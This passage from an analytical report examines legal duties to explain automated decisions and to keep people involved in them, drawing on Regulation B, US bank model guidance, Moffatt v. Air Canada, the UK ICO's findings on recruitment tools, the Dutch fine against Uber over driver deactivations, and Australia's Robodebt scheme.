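The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, which resembles the CJEU's "actually applied". It also addresses the choice of baseline. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented figures, the two methods can give different answers:

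| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant is 5 points short on income and 10 points short on time in the job, so time in the job is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 20 points short on income and 12 on time in the job, so income is the main reason. The commentary accepts either method. That is fair, since both comparisons are true, but an applicant who receives only the list of reasons can't tell which comparison the lender used.

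Regulation B also covers businesses, so a firm that applies for credit can obtain reasons, unlike the carpentry firm under the GDPR. But the regulation would not help either supplier whose invoice was held, because a supplier that delivers first and waits to be paid is giving credit rather than applying for it.

US bank regulators also publish guidance on managing models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, the guidance banks had used since 2011. The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring, vendors' products, and clear roles and responsibilities. This is mostly work for a system owner. The guidance doesn't give customers a right to an explanation or require anyone to own each decision.

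The OCC's guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that regulators won't criticise a bank for not following it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Suppose the invoice company were a large bank. The fraud score at stages A and B would count as a model under the guidance, because it uses statistics to produce an estimate. The agent at stage C would not be covered, because the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Excluding agents avoids advice that might soon be wrong, but it leaves the bank with detailed advice about the model that ranks the queue and none about the agent that closes accounts, which has the most autonomy. In April the regulators said they planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information about how banks use these systems.

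Laws on safe banking, credit and discrimination still apply to whatever a bank does with an agent. The exclusion means only that this guidance doesn't cover how the bank should control the agent.

### Liability for what a system tells people

A company can also be liable for its AI system's mistake without any special rule about AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong advice from a chatbot on its website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot indicated that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

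Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. In February 2024 it found the airline negligent in letting the chatbot give inaccurate information, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need any to find the airline liable, because the website belonged to the airline, the information was wrong and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

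This tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But under its reasoning, if the invoice company's agent promises a supplier payment on Friday and the supplier relies on that, the company would find it hard to argue that the agent alone was responsible for the promise. Accurately explaining why the agent made the promise wouldn't cancel the debt, and neither would naming an employee who was supposed to be watching.

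### What triggers each duty

| Rule | Trigger | Explanation required? | Person required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An automated decision that seriously affects a person | Yes, on request | Yes, on request, if the decision relies on a contract or consent |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A serious decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes, on request |
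| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk system | The overseer must be able to interpret the output | Yes, to oversee the system in use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A serious decision based on a listed high-risk system | Yes, on request | No |
| US credit rules | A refusal of credit | Yes | No |
| US bank guidance | A statistical model at a bank, usually a large one | No | No enforceable duty |

The GDPR and the UK rules depend on both how autonomous the system is and how much the decision affects the person. This gives companies an incentive to add a human reviewer, since doing so can remove the duty to explain. A good reviewer is better for the affected person than an explanation, but a weak one whose review passes for meaningful leaves them with no explanation and little in return. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem, but only for the uses the Act lists.

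None of the duties in the table depends on how many decisions a system makes. A company that holds 300 carpenters' invoices for a month has the same duties to each carpenter as a company that holds only one carpenter's invoice. The law gives each carpenter a way to complain, but a fault that affects all 300 may be visible only to the company. The monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems could reveal such a fault, but the invoice model probably isn't high-risk.

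Much internal use of AI falls outside all these rules. Nobody has a right to know why an invoice was near the bottom of the queue, and no rule in the table requires a company to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A company can also let an agent reorganise its stock or choose between two software vendors without owing anyone an explanation or a human decision. That is reasonable for most such choices, since most of the harm from a mistake falls on the company itself.

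Leaving out the carpentry firm is harder to justify. The firm can sue if the company breaks a contract, and EU law on late payment generally entitles it to interest and at least €40 for each overdue invoice, whether a clerk or a model caused the delay. But if the contract allows the company to stop ordering, the agent can close the firm's account on a false suspicion of fraud. Twenty people may then lose their jobs, and none of the rules in the table gives the firm a right to learn why its account was closed or to have a person hear its side.

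## How organisations have handled it in their own operations

Much of the public record of automated decisions inside organisations comes from complaints, lawsuits and official inquiries, so the published cases lean towards failures. A factory whose warning system works well has little reason to write about it. The five cases in this section, which range from machine maintenance to welfare debts, show what people could see and change when a system was wrong, but they can't show how often these arrangements fail.

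### Maintenance warnings

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes how the chassis division of a German car manufacturer introduced predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings to spot machines that may soon break down. The software issued a warning when a reading crossed a threshold, and a plant operator decided whether the warning mattered and whether to act on it.

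The warnings needed little explanation. Staff had written the first rules from their own experience with the machines, so the rule behind a warning also explained it accurately. The problem was the number of false warnings during testing. Checking each one required an on-site inspection, and operators often pooled the warnings and decided which were urgent enough to check. Better explanations might have helped them decide, but solving the problem meant changing the rules. When a warning proved unfounded, or a machine broke down without one, operators and technical specialists looked for the cause together and considered adjusting the thresholds.

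The factory is more likely to discover a missed fault than the invoice company is to discover a missed fraud, because the fault eventually stops a machine, while the fraud can go unnoticed for good. The factory learns less from the warnings that operators act on, because once they have replaced a part, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

Herrmann notes that letting users refine the system risked making decisions nontransparent, and managers discussed allowing only selected key users to change the warnings. That would have given the thresholds something like a system owner. An operator can own the response to one warning without owning the rule that generates later warnings.

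Herrmann's second case is a pump manufacturer that monitors pumps at its customers' sites. It uses thresholds too, but adds machine learning that looks for unusual patterns in the data. This can reveal faults that nobody has written a rule for, so its warnings don't come with a familiar cause. A team of technical specialists and data analysts works out what an anomaly means and decides what to do, often after consulting the customer. In effect, the team produces the post-hoc explanation and can check it against the pump.

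The account of the car factory is based on company documents and four interviews with people who were still setting up the system. It is much stronger evidence of how they divided the work than of how many breakdowns they prevented.

### AI-written code at Google DeepMind

By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

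That figure measures how much the models still depended on people, not how well people caught the models' mistakes. Someone who tells an agent what to build has steered the change, but may not have read any of the result. People may also have approved the other 12% of changes before they went into use, since a person can approve a change without having helped to make it.

Reviewers of AI-written code need to know unusually little about the model's reasons, because they can read the change and run it. An engineer can test whether a new payment routine sends money twice, and the model's account of why it wrote the routine that way adds little. This kind of review is weakest against hidden errors, which most reviewers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix.

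Engineers can usually restore the previous version of a program, so many coding errors are easy to fix, but they can't recall payments that the faulty version has already sent. A sensible sign-off rule would therefore depend more on what a change can affect once it is running than on whether a person or an AI wrote it. A change to the colour of a button may need only automatic tests and a later spot check. A change to the software that pays suppliers needs a named engineer who has read it and can stop its release.

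### Job applications in the UK

Job applicants can't undo a rejection themselves. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. The employers mostly used automated tools early in the process, for graduate schemes and jobs that attract many applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* list tools that scored CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and performance in behavioural games. Some tools assessed the language, tone and content of speech in video interviews to predict an applicant's personality type.

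The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice the employers were making decisions without meaningful human involvement, although most of them thought they were using these tools to support decisions. Hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates for the next stage by hand. In the paper's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

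The manager clicks "reject" each time, and is therefore a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The manager owns the decisions to invite green candidates, having weighed their answers, but nobody owns the rejections. The bottom of the clerks' queue at stage A has the same problem, except that here the people at the bottom are waiting for an answer.

The pattern is hard to avoid when there are many applications. In an example from the ICO, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At least 9,900 of its decisions will be rejections, which a busy manager is least likely to examine. Spending three minutes on each application would take one manager 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work. An employer that buys a tool to avoid this work can't claim that a manager reviews every application.

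The manager in the case study could already open each candidate's answers but didn't read them, so a better explanation of the scores would have helped little. The answers are better evidence than a list of feature attributions because a manager can use them to check directly whether a score is right.

Candidates could tell that a tool was involved, but many employers gave them only general information about it or referred them to another company's privacy policy. Because the employers didn't think they were making automated decisions, they hadn't put the required safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

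The ICO also rejects the argument that people are involved in the decision because recruiters and psychologists help design the scoring. It says they do this long before anyone applies, so their work can't alter a particular outcome. The person who decided how much weight to give "resourcefulness" is therefore a system owner rather than a decision owner. They should answer for that choice, but they have never considered the applicant who scored badly on it.

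Employers can now either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards, including a human review on request. For 10,000 applications, the second option is probably more honest. But only candidates who ask will get a review, and a rejected graduate with thirty other applications open may not bother.

The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* also calls on employers to tell candidates how accurate the tool is. Accuracy is hard to measure because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job. Some employers reported that retention had improved because the tools picked out the "right" candidates, but they could observe only the people the tools had let through. To learn about the others, an employer would have to interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants, as the invoice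 company samples its low-scored invoices.

The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) says that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and that they committed to acting on its recommendations. The report does not name the employers or describe actual harm to applicants, because the ICO studied their procedures and not the outcomes. It was not an audit. The employers volunteered, and those with more to hide were presumably less likely to do so, so procedures across all employers may be worse than the report suggests. The findings also can't show how many good applicants the tools turned away, or whether unaided managers would have turned away fewer.

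### Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud and cut off their work, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for this. The agent at the original stage C does roughly the same to suppliers.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which covers events between 2018 and 2022. If Uber's software suspected fraud, or a driver's customer ratings fell too low, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

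Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch one on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority found two violations. Uber had let software alone make decisions that seriously affected people, and it hadn't told drivers enough about this.

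Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped. According to Sterling, Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that none became permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

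The last point contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings, and the appeal may have to settle it. It also fits badly with what *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company as saying, which is that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This implies that it once did, though the wording may only be a loose paraphrase.

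Uber argued that the fine was out of proportion, saying that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The regulator hasn't published a total either. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The amount therefore partly reflects the company's size and is a poor guide to how many drivers lost income.

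The regulator objected that nobody had checked the suspicions before the drivers lost their income. It could have found a violation even if every suspected driver had cheated, so the case isn't evidence that Uber's software was inaccurate.

### Uber's reviewers in an earlier case

Uber had already lost a related case in which it said that people did check. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the case of four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the procedure Uber presented to the court. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team then made the final decision, with instructions to consider facts besides the software's findings.

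On paper this resembles the redesigned stage C, with two reviewers instead of one. The court reached different conclusions about the four drivers:

| | What Uber's message told the driver | Contact before the deactivation | The court's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Fraud, without details | No evidence of any | Software alone made the decision |
| Driver 3 | The behaviour that led to the deactivation | A personal interview | A person had plausibly taken part |

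For the other three, Uber couldn't explain how its reviewers had influenced the outcome. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, translates the court's finding as "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary of the ruling, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding what to do. A company will have trouble proving that its reviewers could disagree with the software if it keeps no record of them doing so.

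Driver 3 received both a more detailed message and an interview, but the court relied on the interview. This makes sense because an interview, unlike a message stating what the company believes, lets the company learn something, such as that a road was closed on the day of a supposed detour. Still, the court found only that a person had plausibly taken part in the decision about driver 3, not that the person had decided well.

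Because of the interview, driver 3 also lost the claim to an explanation. The court ruled that the right to one covers only fully automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary in a Dutch legal journal, Metikoš (2023) criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person finally makes.

The other three were entitled to an explanation. Metikoš reports that it had to cover the factors behind the decision and their relative weight, and be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber objected that this information was a trade secret and could help people get around its fraud checks, but the court held that this didn't justify withholding everything. The drivers' union ADCU says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a district court later found that Uber had not properly explained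 the decisions to two of the drivers. The penalty was rising by €4,000 a day.

### Whether a better explanation would have cured the fault

The 2026 fine was for two violations, and telling drivers how the system worked would have prevented only one of them. The other concerned decisions that "should have been looked at first by a human being," as Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said in a statement that PPC Land quotes.

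An explanation could still have reduced the harm from a false suspicion of fraud. If the app had told a driver, "We suspended you because this trip was 9 kilometres long and the usual route is 6," the driver could have replied with a photograph of the roadworks that caused the detour. That would have helped only if someone at Uber read the reply and could reactivate the account the same day.

A fuller explanation would have helped less with low ratings. "Your average rating is below our limit" is already a faithful explanation that the driver can understand. But the driver may believe that passengers mark them down for their accent, or that a few drunk customers on Saturday nights pulled the average down. The software cannot take either possibility into account, and explaining the calculation in more detail would not change that. A person has to look at the ratings and decide whether they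 are a fair reason to end someone's livelihood.

Uber's point that most fraud suspensions were brief deserves some weight. A platform may need to block a suspected fraudster within seconds, before anyone can read the file, just as the invoice company may need to hold a payment. But when the company releases a held payment, the supplier gets the money it was owed, while a reinstated driver doesn't recover the fares lost during the suspension. If Uber wants to suspend drivers before reviewing their cases, it could have someone review each suspension within hours and pay those it wrongly suspects for the time they lost. Ending an account should wait for a person's decision, because a rating that has been low for months doesn't require immediate action.

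### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used no AI, and anyone could have followed its calculation. It still went worse than any of the other cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 *Report*.

The scheme began with a pilot in 2015. A computer compared a person's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks. If the figures didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for pay from several years earlier. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system could spread the annual figure evenly across the two-week periods and calculate a debt from the average.

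With invented figures, the error is easy to see. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives a benefit of A$500 in each. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, without claiming anything. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, someone who earns A$1,000 is entitled to only A$100:

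false debt = 13 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$5,200

She owes nothing, but the system has counted half her wages in months when she earned none. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the agency left that work to the people it suspected, and no official had to decide that a particular person owed the money. In 2021, a federal judge who approved a settlement put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.76 billion.

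The model here fully met Rudin's standard of interpretability. If every letter had said "we divided your annual income by 26", the explanation would have been perfectly faithful, and some recipients could have replied that they had worked for only half the year. But they would still have needed their old payslips and someone willing to look at them, and people who were ill, homeless or frightened of the agency were badly placed to dispute the calculation.

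The ICO holds that when a recruitment system filters out applicants with a yes-or-no question, such as whether they may legally work in the UK, the outcome is not a decision, because the system only enforces a fixed rule. That is reasonable for a question the applicant answers directly, but the approach looks less safe after Robodebt, where the fault lay in the fixed rule itself.

Reviews of individual cases didn't fix the problem either. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals set aside debts because an average didn't prove what somebody had earned in a given fortnight. The government didn't appeal against those rulings, but it kept averaging until November 2019. The tribunal members could cancel only the debts that came before them, and the power to stop new debt letters lay with the ministers and senior officials who ran the scheme. Lawyers in the department responsible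 for welfare policy had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law.

The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed that a public body monitor and audit such systems. An outside expert could have quickly found the averaging step before the first letter went out. But the government's own lawyers had found it too, and the scheme still went ahead, so the auditor would also need a way to make the government stop.
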